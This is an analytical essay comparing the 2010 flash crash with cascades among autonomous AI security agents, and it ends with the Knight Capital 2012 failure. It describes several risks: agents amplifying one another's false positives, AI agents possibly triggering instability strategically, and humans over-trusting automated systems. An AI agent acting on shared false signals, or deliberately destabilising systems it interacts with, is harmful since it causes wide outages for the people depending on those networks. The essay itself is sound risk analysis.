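# The 2010 Flash Crash as an Analogy for Interacting Autonomous Security Agents

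## Security agents, trading algorithms and how errors spread

A security agent is software that detects suspected attacks on computers and acts against them with little or no human approval. The newest agents use a language model to choose the action. Organisations run these agents on networks they share with suppliers and customers, so one agent's action can change the data another agent receives. Could many security agents, each responding sensibly to its own data, together turn one mistake into a wide outage?

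In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another's trades and helped turn one large sale into a market-wide fall that mostly reversed within the hour. Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the crash as an analogy for what groups of AI agents might do.

### What a security agent observes and does

Suppose an employee's account signs in from Leeds at nine o'clock and from Singapore at ten past. Nobody can travel that fast, so an agent that monitors sign-ins ends both sessions and revokes the password. This is a protective action, meaning a step to contain a suspected attack. Other examples are blocking an address, isolating a machine from the network and quarantining a software package. If a thief had the password, the agent has stopped a break-in. But the employee may only have turned on a privacy service that routes traffic through Singapore.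 In that case the agent has produced a false positive, meaning it has classed a harmless event as malicious, and the employee cannot work until the help desk restores access.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for autonomous cyber defence, describes two platforms that security teams already run. One collects records from individual computers, the network and the servers, and raises an alert when the records match a detection rule. The other then carries out a scripted response, called a playbook.

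Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, describes a more ambitious kind of agent, which grew out of a NATO research project. It would run on the machine it defends, such as a vehicle, because malware may cut the machine off from any remote control centre. It would identify what is happening, plan a multi-step response, carry it out and learn from the result. Kott calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher", though he grants that existing tools already stop suspicious connections and quarantine files. When time runs short, the agent would skip the planning and use simple rules of the form "if this, do that".

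Kott accepts that an agent may harm a friendly computer, and he weighs that risk against the losses from doing nothing. His agents may also ask one another to cut a connection, or pool their data until they reach a consistent conclusion. These exchanges might catch a false positive, but they might also lead other agents to act on it.

### How much authority agents held in 2026

Security agents in 2026 had less authority than Kott's design would give them. According to *BlueSTAR*, defenders have automated detection and scripted responses but not higher-level decisions. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly reports that progress has centred on automating workflows, and that giving agents the power to act without risking cascading or irreversible failures remains an open problem. However, the survey also describes IBM's ATOM platform, whose agents resolve many incidents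 within seconds.

Prototype designers tend to require human approval for irreversible actions. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a second agent must validate any reversible containment step before it is carried out, and a human must authorise irreversible changes to the network. The paper reports that security executives ask about the cost of false positives and about undoing actions before they will authorise any autonomous agent. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proof of concept, also sends high-risk actions to a person, but presents this as a way to build analysts' trust before full automation.

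Judging each action by how easily it can be reversed, though, misses the combined effect of many actions. Disconnecting ten thousand laptops causes an outage, even if each one is easy to reconnect.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares human review with automatic response in a simulation, using a language model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day run. With a human reviewing every alert, the simulated team contained 32 cases, with a median containment time of 28.7 minutes. Under the automatic policy, the software immediately isolated a machine or account whenever the model called it malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. The median time fell to 8.9 minutes, but the number of contained cases fell to 17, partly because the model had closed some real attacks as harmless. The software took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity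 that resembled an attack, such as an engineer working during an incident. Raising the threshold to 0.95 still left 1.3 wrongful actions among 14 a day. These are simulated figures from one model and one short run, so the exact rate means little. Still, if roughly one action in eight is wrongful and other systems react to it, a cascade has many chances to start.

Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people who work in security operations, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a military example of over-reliance from 2003, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but didn't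 because they trusted it.

Even so, security executives are pressing for more automation. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, they argue that human review cannot keep pace with automated attackers. They cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 criminals took 29 minutes on average to move from one compromised machine to the next, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. That average is almost exactly the median containment time of the simulated human reviewers. This makes the executives' case look stronger than one might expect from people who sell the automation. One of them, Gonen Fink of Palo Alto Networks, would have software handle known threats entirely and leave new ones to people. He also says that some customers still hesitate to let the technology make decisions on unknown threats.

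Errors can spread without very capable agents. The trading programs of 2010 contained no language models. Security teams already run playbooks, and one that blocks any address a partner organisation has just blocked can pass on a false positive without a language model.

### Terms from financial markets

An order is an instruction to buy or sell, often with a limit on the price. A trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree on a price, and the price people quote for a share is usually the price of its latest trade. Liquidity is how much anyone can buy or sell without moving the price much.

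Suppose buyers stand ready to take 1,000 shares at $20.00, 1,000 at $19.99 and 1,000 at $19.98. Someone who sells 3,000 shares at once pushes the price down by two cents. If most of those buyers withdraw, leaving bids for only 1,000 shares at $20.00 and 2,000 at $19.00, the same sale pushes the price down by a dollar. Nothing about the company has changed, but a program that tracks only the price cannot distinguish this drop from one caused by bad news.

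A market maker earns money by standing ready to buy from sellers and sell to buyers, which supplies liquidity. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold few positions for long. These firms often act as market makers when markets are calm, but many are free to stop when markets become turbulent.

A futures contract binds two parties to trade something on a later date at a price fixed now. Futures on a share index let an investor in effect sell the whole market with one order, and the large sale of May 2010 was a sale of these futures. A trading halt is a pause that starts automatically when a price moves too far too fast.

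### Interaction cascades, common-cause failures and gain

In an interaction cascade, harm spreads as each system reacts to what other systems have just done. For example, one company's agent might wrongly block a supplier's server. A second company's agent treats the block as evidence of a break-in and revokes the supplier's credentials. The supplier's own agent then mistakes the failed logins for an attack and isolates the machines that sent them.

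In a common-cause failure, many systems fail together because they share an input, a model or a fault, without reacting to one another. For example, a vendor might send a faulty detection rule to all its customers, and every copy of its agent would quarantine the same harmless file on the same morning.

An interaction cascade can be told apart from a faulty rule by considering what would happen if every connection between the affected organisations were cut just after the first error. The cascade would stop at the first company, but the rule would still do all its damage because each customer already has it.

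*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of trading programs that run on language models, uses two market events to draw the same distinction. When a hacked Associated Press account published a false headline, every automated reader reacted at once to the same unverified source. In the flash crash, by contrast, participants that behaved correctly on their own inputs amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. Real events can combine the two mechanisms: a shared fault may set off the first hundred false positives, and reactions to those may cause the rest.

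Whether a cascade grows depends on its gain, the average number of further protective actions that each protective action triggers. Each round of reactions is larger than the last if the gain is above one, while the reactions dwindle and stop if it is below one. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses the same idea, which it calls a branching process, to work out when one compromised agent can start an outbreak among others.

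A single action can account for a high average. Ninety-nine blocks may provoke no reaction, while the hundredth falls on a login service that a thousand companies use and provokes enough reactions to lift the average above one. Gain also depends on what the agents may do without asking. It is lower when a person must approve each step and refuses some of them, or when an agent can only raise an alert.

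### Who compared AI agents with the flash crash

In a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues catalogue what can go wrong when AI agents interact. They place the flash crash under "destabilising dynamics" and describe it as a feedback loop, in which each program's actions alter the conditions that the others respond to. They distinguish flash crashes from other feedback loops by their speed. Because competition pushes firms to run programs that act much faster than their human overseers, Hammond and colleagues expect more instability wherever fast agents become more common.

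They note that later studies concluded high-frequency programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. A footnote adds that agents may also all sell at the same moment because they follow the same signal with similar strategies, and that the problem could grow if a handful of AI models powered a vast number of agents. That is a common-cause failure, whereas the main text describes an interaction cascade. The proposed remedies are enforced pauses for runaway interaction, and diverse models and gradual updates for shared faults.

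The report discusses defensive agents in a separate chapter on security, where it suggests that networks of agents could help detect threats and stop a local breach from cascading. It does not connect those agents with the flash crash.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. It reuses Hammond's flash crash case study, with acknowledgement, and adds that AI agents would probably have more flexible means of exploiting such moments, or might even trigger instability strategically. It classifies the case under "cascade attacks", which suggests a hostility that the original does not. The paper is also inconsistent about blame. The case study repeats that the algorithms did not cause the crash, but a later passage, citing the same study, presents the crash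 as a demonstration that trading algorithms can collectively trigger a plunge.

This paper also covers cyber defence, including simulated contests in which several agents must protect a network together, and it predicts response agents that quarantine breaches. One passage comes close to the question of how errors spread. People who supervise AI tools in security operations tire of alerts and trust the tools too much, the researchers write, and this can "enable cascading decision failures". The weak point there is the human supervisor. The paper discusses the flash crash in a separate case study, which does not connect it to the defensive agents.

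*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) is an early concept paper on the broader problem of programs that interact in a shared environment without their makers knowing which other programs are there. Its clearest example involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the cheapest rival offer, and the other's at 1.270589 times. Each rule made commercial sense on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day, until a book about flies cost more than $23 million. One seller eventually noticed and switched the program off.

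Chiodo and Müller add the flash crash as a faster example of the same thing, and they partly blame a trader who placed large orders that he meant to cancel. In another of their examples, electricity companies all work out the same best moment to switch on their customers' devices, and the surge destabilises the grid. No company reacts to another there, so their term "collision" covers common-cause failures as well as cascades. Their main examples come from roads, shops, markets and power grids, not cyber defence, but the setting they describe fits security agents well because a company seldom knows what its suppliers' agents will do. They also observe that the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of systems, so halving the systems cuts the interactions to a quarter.

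*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control over AI. Although the market fell in minutes, the move to automated trading that made the fall possible had taken years.

The version of the analogy closest to cyber defence comes from Gideon Lichfield (2025), in a Bloomberg column of 24 November 2025 called *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*. The column is also on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier because it discusses *Rewiring Democracy*, the book Schneier wrote with Nathan Sanders. Lichfield asks readers to imagine a market flash crash that could run through "all networked systems in the world". He calls Hammond's report for the Cooperative AI Foundation probably the most comprehensive survey of the field. The paper by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues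 also relies on that report, so it and the column add little independent support.

Lichfield's column opens with an invented disaster set in July 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and its customers' AI agents automatically start up servers at other cloud firms. Agents at those firms interpret the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack, lock out new customers and slow service for existing ones. These protective responses to a false positive spread the outage's effects to other companies, and they are the only step in the scenario that involves a security decision. The disruption spreads to power companies, which impose rolling blackouts, and then to driverless cars and share trading. Lichfield says that the story is fiction and that experts could dispute the details.

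## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Lichfield's outage is fictional, but there is a record of every futures trade in the crash he borrows from, including the accounts on both sides and the time to the second. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, used such records to write the standard account of the afternoon, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They took almost five months to reconstruct a fall that lasted minutes, and economists, exchanges and prosecutors argued about its causes for years afterward.

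Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts before the crash began, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost more than 300 points by 2:42 p.m. (all times are New York time). Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the report, that sellers were already having trouble finding buyers by mid-afternoon.

### A sale tied to trading volume

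At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades only electronically. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or roughly $55,000 that afternoon. The company sold the futures so that, if the market fell, gains on them would offset losses on shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas.

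The company sold the contracts through a program. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take. Selling a small, fixed share of the trading volume is a sensible way to avoid overwhelming buyers, because a busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one.

Only two single-day sales in the previous twelve months had been at least as large, and the same company had made one of them. It made that sale with a mixture of manual trading and several programs that took price, time and volume into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. According to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, the whole sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes, so it was at least fifteen times as fast.

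### How the buyers ran out

At first the market absorbed the sales. High-frequency traders and other short-term traders bought some of the contracts, and investors who wanted to hold them for longer bought others. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between linked markets, also bought contracts. The E-mini's price should move together with that of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds a basket of shares tracking the S&P 500 and trades like a single share. When the fund company's sales made the E-mini slightly cheaper, arbitrageurs bought it and sold SPY or the individual shares in the index. This moved part of the selling pressure from the futures market to the share market.

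High-frequency traders do not hold what they buy for long, and within minutes they were selling too, competing with the fund company for the remaining buyers. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, the E-mini and SPY each fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders then bought and resold contracts among themselves, which the staff of the CFTC and SEC called a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading in those 14 seconds, but their net holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

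By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold an average of about 2,600 contracts a minute since 2:32. At that pace, it could have filled all the remaining buy orders by itself in about 24 seconds.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), an early draft of the main academic study of the event, traces the price through its fall and recovery.

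| Time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00, then 1,062.00 | Heavy selling continues with few buyers left |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange's safeguard pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back where it started |

The usual figure for the E-mini's fall, 5.1%, covers only the drop to 1,070. The E-mini lost about 6.4% from peak to trough, and it fell the last 14 points within about a second.

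### The five-second pause

The futures exchange's Stop Logic safeguard triggered the pause automatically. It checks trades before they happen and stops trading for five seconds if the next trade would be more than six index points from the centre of the permitted range. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5 points. During a pause traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but no order can trade. The exchange then restarts the market as it does every morning, with an auction that matches the waiting orders at a single price.

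Trading resumed three-quarters of a point above the low. The price wavered for about five seconds and then climbed, with interruptions, for twenty minutes. According to the regulators' staff, the pause eased some of the selling pressure and gave buyers time to return. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues recommended wider use of such pauses, because an auction makes traders pool their orders instead of racing to trade ahead of one another.

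We can't tell from a single event whether the pause caused the recovery. The price had fallen so far that bargain hunters might have arrived in the next few seconds anyway. But the recovery can't be explained by the big seller having finished, because its program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the remaining 40,000 while the price was rising.

### The feedback in numbers

Suppose that 20,000 contracts change hands in an ordinary minute. The program sells 9% of that, or 1,800 contracts, in the next minute. Then high-frequency traders start reselling contracts to one another, until 60,000 change hands in a minute. The program now sells 5,400 a minute, three times as many, even though no new investor has arrived and nobody wants to hold more contracts than before. Those sales push the price down further, which gives the high-frequency traders more reason to resell what they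 have just bought, and their resales raise the volume again.

In the burst of trading before the pause, volume was a misleading measure of demand. Fast traders bought and sold 27,000 contracts in about a quarter of a minute, but they bought only about 200 more than they sold. Because the program was set to sell nine per cent of volume, their trading called for roughly 2,400 further sales.

This loop also has a gain, defined here as the number of further sales that each sale by the program triggers. If a contract sold by the program changes hands three times within a minute, it adds three to the volume, and the program sells 0.27 more contracts in the next minute. Those sales trigger another 0.07, and so on, for a total of about 0.37 extra sales. The gain exceeds one only if each contract changes hands more than eleven times a minute. That is conceivable among traders who hold contracts for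 seconds, but the published figures do not show that it happened. The loop through volume probably sped up the sale but did not run away by itself.

The company wanted to sell only 75,000 contracts, so the feedback could speed up the sales but not increase their total. It did harm by concentrating an afternoon's selling in the minutes when buyers were scarcest.

Even the speed of the selling cannot fully explain the collapse. The program sold about 2,600 contracts a minute during the thirteen minutes of the fall. If CME's figure of twenty minutes for the whole program is right, it sold the remaining 40,000 at roughly 6,000 a minute, more than twice as fast, while the price rose. The rule should sell this quickly when volume stays high. Since the faster selling did not stop the recovery, the collapse must have depended heavily on how few people were willing to buy at 2:45.

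### The programs that withdrew

The futures market was recovering by 2:46, but hundreds of individual shares were still falling. The pause had applied only to the futures, and the share market had lost its buyers in a different way.

Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares had systems that paused automatically when prices moved too far too fast. Their staff then had to work out whether the market had fallen or the data were wrong. A firm cannot tell immediately if it sees a large company's shares drop by a third in a few minutes, and it can lose a great deal of money by guessing. There was reason to doubt the data. By one analysis of that day's records, some prices from the New York Stock Exchange reached the public data feed up to five minutes late, with time stamps that made them look current. Some firms came back with smaller orders, and others stopped trading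 altogether.

Another source of buying disappeared at the same time. Brokers usually pass small investors' orders to firms called internalisers, which fill them from their own holdings instead of sending them to an exchange. That afternoon the internalisers protected themselves by sending most of these orders to the exchanges, which added sell orders to a market whose buyers were leaving.

Some of the orders were then filled at prices nobody had meant to trade at. Market makers often had to show a price at all times, and those that did not want to trade would post stub quotes, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000. A market order to sell has no minimum price, so once it has used up the real bids it trades against the next one, even at a cent. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture and seven other large companies briefly sold for one cent, while some shares in Apple and the auction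 house Sotheby's traded at about $100,000. Procter & Gamble fell by nearly 37% and recovered within minutes.

Stop-loss orders made this worse. These are standing instructions to sell a share once its price falls to a certain level, and many small investors use them to limit their losses. If a share trades at $40 and investors have set stop-loss orders at $38, $36 and $34, a fall to $38 triggers a sale, which in a thin market can push the price to $36 and trigger another. The orders protect investors in an ordinary fall, but in this market they could sell shares for almost nothing.

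Two opposite kinds of behaviour therefore caused the damage. The fund company's program and the stop-loss orders kept trading under rules that no longer suited the market, while the share-trading firms and the internalisers withdrew to protect themselves, which left everyone else with fewer buyers. The firms that withdrew were following a rule to stop trading when prices looked strange, which is also an obvious fix for a program that sells into a collapse.

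The futures pause was also a protective stop, but it worked differently because it applied to everyone. Nobody could sell while it lasted, and when it ended, the waiting buyers and sellers traded at a single price. In the share market, each firm decided for itself when to leave, but the sellers stayed. A security agent that disconnects its own company from a supplier is much more like one of those firms than like the exchange.

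### The recovery and the cancelled trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 values. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back at its earlier level, and most shares had returned to ordinary prices after firms checked their data and resumed trading. The Dow was down almost 1,000 points at 2:47 but recovered most of its sudden loss within twenty minutes.

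After the crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from the reference price, a threshold they had not announced in advance. Someone who had sold a $50 share for $19 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $21 did not. A trader who bought at a 70% discount and resold the shares for a profit minutes later could have the purchase cancelled but not the resale. Some traders therefore lost money even though prices recovered quickly, and traders who expect such cancellations have one more reason to stay out of the next panic. Regulators later wrote clearer rules for cancelling trades and introduced halts for individual shares.

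### How much did one sale explain?

CME Group disputed the regulators' account within a day. It argued that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded on 6 May, and that the company selling them sold more than half while the market was rising. The company accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, which ended at the market's low. In CME's view, the market was already falling for good economic reasons, and the program was a normal way to hedge.

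CME had an interest in the answer because the fall began on its exchange. Its comparison of the program's sales with the whole day's trading is weak, because much of that volume came from short-term traders passing the same contracts among themselves. The more relevant comparison is with purchases by investors willing to keep the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated that investors who bought steadily took about 50,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes of the fall. The 35,000 that the program sold were a very large order by comparison.

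The figure of 5% is harder to dismiss. The program's delay could explain part of it, because the program set its selling by the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, selling 9% of the earlier volume amounts to only 4.5% of the new one. But volume would have had to double every minute for the whole three and a half minutes to explain the figure completely. More than 95% of the selling in the steepest part of the fall came from others, which is consistent with either a single seller setting off a chain of reactions or, as CME believed, many people deciding to sell at once.

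The same draft study offers some evidence for each reading. Steady sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net during the fall, about fifteen times as many as in the same minutes on the previous three days. The fund company had sold at most 35,000 of these, so other sellers supplied more than half. Steady buyers bought about ten times as much as usual, but still 30,000 contracts less than the steady sellers sold. The records show which accounts sold but not why, so a sale made out of worry about Greece looks the same as one made because the price had just dropped.

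A second objection came from Nanex, a market data analysis company, which matched 6,438 of the program's trades against the exchange's records and concluded that the program had never sold directly to a buyer whose order was already waiting. Instead, according to Nanex, it posted offers slightly above the current price and waited for someone to accept them. If so, it could not have used up the waiting buy orders itself, though its offers would still have added to the supply. Nanex added that the regulators, or the academics whose work they used, must have mistaken some other program's trades for this one's.

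In a separate study of the big seller's trades, the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever buyers will pay. The 2017 *Journal of Finance* version of *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, cites this result against Nanex. It contradicts Nanex's claim that the seller never took a waiting bid, because a market order always does. But much of the selling was still patient, as Nanex described, which weakens the picture of a program that simply drove the price down.

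The academic study and the official report are also less independent than they appear. The regulators based part of their account on a preliminary version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, and Kirilenko had been the CFTC's chief economist. Agreement between the study and the report about what started the fall is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

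### What high-frequency traders did

The study's conclusion about high-frequency traders became more cautious across versions. The 2011 draft concluded that they had not triggered the crash but that their responses to the heavy selling made prices more volatile. The 2014 version concluded that they "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract of the published article states only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. Hammond and colleagues' summary of the crash, which the literature on AI agents has reused, closely matches the 2014 wording.

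In their 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues classed sixteen accounts, out of more than 15,000, as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded over 1.45 million contracts on 6 May, almost a third of the total, but their combined position rarely exceeded 3,000 contracts, long or short. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this was too small, compared with a sale of 75,000 contracts, to cause the fall or prevent it, unless the traders had drastically changed their strategies.

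However, a trader's holdings are a poor measure of the effect that trader can have on the market. The fast traders could pass on 27,000 contracts in fifteen seconds and hold almost nothing at the end, while the volume they created caused the selling program to sell faster. The 2014 version describes how they could also move prices without keeping a position. Suppose that only 100 contracts' worth of buy orders remain at 1,100.00. A fast trader notices that sellers are arriving, sells into those last orders and then offers to buy at 1,099.75. A slower seller who meant to sell at 1,100.00 now gets a quarter of a point less, or $12.50 per contract. In a calm market these small moves up and down roughly cancel out, but when almost everyone is selling, they are all downward and each makes the price fall a little sooner. Kirilenko and colleagues added that the practice raises costs for ordinary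 market makers, who may then hold less and so be less able to absorb a large sale. They could not measure that cost directly because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data after the first version appeared.

The published study tested behaviour more carefully. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by their trading on 3, 4 and 5 May and kept each account in the same category on 6 May. Sorting accounts by what they did on the day of the crash might have dropped any trader who panicked. They compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, and this relationship was the same during the crash as on the days before. The relationship between holdings and price did change for the slower market makers, who normally bought when the price dipped.

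The fast traders and the market makers took on little risk. Over the four days their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the large sale. Economic theory predicts something like this. In a model by the economists Huang and Wang, firms that stand ready to trade all day choose to carry too little capacity for a sudden rush of sellers, because staying ready has a constant cost. When a rush comes, the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers, even without bad news. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) added in *‘Flash Crash’*, a plain-language summary, that fast traders are not simply electronic versions of the old market makers, since they buy before prices rise and sell before they fall.

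The finding that the pattern did not change shows that the high-frequency traders did not panic or malfunction, but it does not show that their normal behaviour was harmless on an abnormal afternoon. The 2014 version argues that it was not. The result is also an average for a category, because the CFTC's confidentiality rules required the researchers to group accounts, so one or two firms could have behaved quite differently from the rest.

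### Links between markets

All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so Kirilenko and colleagues could follow every account. But their data contain little information about the connections between that exchange and the many places where shares trade. Menkveld and Yueshen looked for a weakness in those connections and argued that the normal relationship between the E-mini and SPY may have broken down during the crash and the recovery.

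If the E-mini drops below the price that SPY implies, arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. A large seller of futures can therefore reach share buyers through the arbitrageurs. When the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can trade only with buyers in the futures market, and the same amount of selling lowers the price much more. On this view, a large part of the problem was that sellers could no longer reach buyers in other markets.

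This seems to conflict with the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures into shares. The two can be reconciled if the arbitrage link between the markets worked early in the fall and failed later. Until about 2:44 the E-mini and SPY fell by similar amounts, which is consistent with a working link. If the link then weakened, that would help to explain why the E-mini ran so short of buyers at 2:45. While it worked, arbitrage spread the selling pressure to shares but also reduced it in futures. A rule that cut the link at 2:41 might have protected shares from the futures market but left the futures market worse off.

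Madhavan, an economist who examined exchange-traded funds on the day, also found evidence that fragmentation mattered. Trading in the funds that fell as far as stub quotes was unusually fragmented across venues. When bids are spread thinly over a dozen venues, an order sent to one can exhaust the bids there and trade at an absurd price while better bids remain elsewhere. This applies more to the individual shares and funds that collapsed after 2:45 than to the E-mini, which traded on only one venue.

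Some researchers also claimed that the crash could have been predicted. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara devised a measure of how likely market makers are to be trading with people who know more than they do. Market makers lose money to better-informed traders, so a high reading should mean that they are about to leave the market. The three researchers reported abnormal readings in the hours before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko checked the claim that the measure had reached its highest level ever an hour beforehand. They found that one version had been higher on 71 earlier days, nearly 12% of the days before the crash in their sample, and that another had been higher on 189. An alarm set at that level would have sounded every few days without a crash following. The market probably was fragile that afternoon, as thin trading and Chilton's description suggest, but it had often been about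 as fragile without collapsing.

### Navinder Sarao's deceptive orders

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, with 22 criminal counts, including fraud and market manipulation. He is the trader whom Chiodo and Müller partly blame. The case centred on spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders.

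The E-mini market displays the buy and sell orders waiting at the ten nearest price levels on each side, without the traders' names. If one spoofer places a large number of sell orders just above the current price, they look like orders from many sellers. Other traders, and programs that use the displayed orders as a signal, may lower their bids or sell before the expected selling begins. When the price falls, the spoofer buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders.

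According to the charges, Sarao had altered commercial trading software to place and cancel orders automatically. Just before the crash he had sell orders in the market worth about $200 million, which the software replaced or modified 19,000 times before he cancelled them. The CFTC claimed that he was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the futures market. Sarao later pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020, after prosecutors stressed how much he had cooperated, a court sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

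He admitted deceiving other traders, but his plea does not establish how much of the fall he caused. At about $55,000 a contract, his $200 million of orders came to some 3,600 contracts, roughly a twentieth of the fund company's sale. That was still more than three times the 1,050 contracts of buy orders left at 2:45:28, and displayed orders can influence other traders even if they are never filled. But prosecutors said he had manipulated the market since 2009, which means he was doing much the same on many days when the market did not crash. The journalist John Bates compared the charge to blaming lightning for a fire, since a market that one man could bring down was already dangerous.

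The academic study could not have settled the question, because its records contain only completed trades and omit orders cancelled before they trade. A researcher who relied on them would see only how other traders reacted to such orders, and might easily attribute their selling to nerves. Of the suggested causes, only Sarao's orders involved deliberate deception. They are a reminder that someone who understands how automated systems react can supply the signal that sets them off.

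### The story of algorithms running wild

The popular explanation formed quickly. In a survey in late June 2010, three months before the regulators published their findings, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to that day's price swings.

Automation mattered in the crash, but the evidence points to programs that worked as their owners had intended. Manual trading over several hours would have given buyers time to notice the sale, and people would probably have refused to sell Accenture for a cent, as the SEC's chairwoman, Mary Schapiro, later told Congress. But the selling program sold 9% of the volume it measured, as it was meant to. The fast traders, at least on average, traded as they had on the days before, and the firms that left the share market did so because they had hit their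 own safety limits. A test of any one of these systems on the quiet afternoon of 3 May would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

Accounts of the crash disagree about how much each participant contributed, and a few give the fund company little role. They offer much less support for the idea that a single participant caused it. Chilton wrote that "there was no one culprit", and later studies have mostly added further possible contributors. This is bad news for designers of security agents, because removing the worst-behaved program is much easier than finding a combination of reasonable rules that becomes dangerous when the buyers leave.

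Gao and Mizrach studied American shares from 1993 to 2011 and found breakdowns in market quality in every year, including years before high-frequency trading was common. Apart from the financial crisis, the breakdowns became less frequent after new rules in the 2000s changed how exchanges connected to one another, and 2010 was not an unusual year by their count. Automation may have made crashes faster and more widespread without making them more common.

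## Three later market failures: 2012, 2013 and 2015

The crash of 2010 had so many contributors that nobody can say exactly how much each one mattered. The causes of three later failures are easier to separate. In 2012 faulty software at one firm made millions of unintended trades. In 2013 many programs sold shares at the same moment because of one false headline. In 2015 the safeguards that exchanges had adopted after the flash crash interfered with one another, and traders lost the prices they needed to value hundreds of funds.

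### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that traded for customers and for itself, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold about 397 million shares, nearly all of them by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

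The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. The router has to count the shares it has already bought so that it stops at 1,000.

Until 2003 Knight used a router feature called Power Peg, which kept a count so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight then stopped using the feature but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which from then on had no way to stop when an order was complete.

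In 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Orders meant for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which code the router runs. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. They planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that a "yes" would start only the new code. But the technician who installed the new code in late July missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

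On 1 August seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It kept sending small orders for each customer's order, however many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million.

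### How the repair spread the fault

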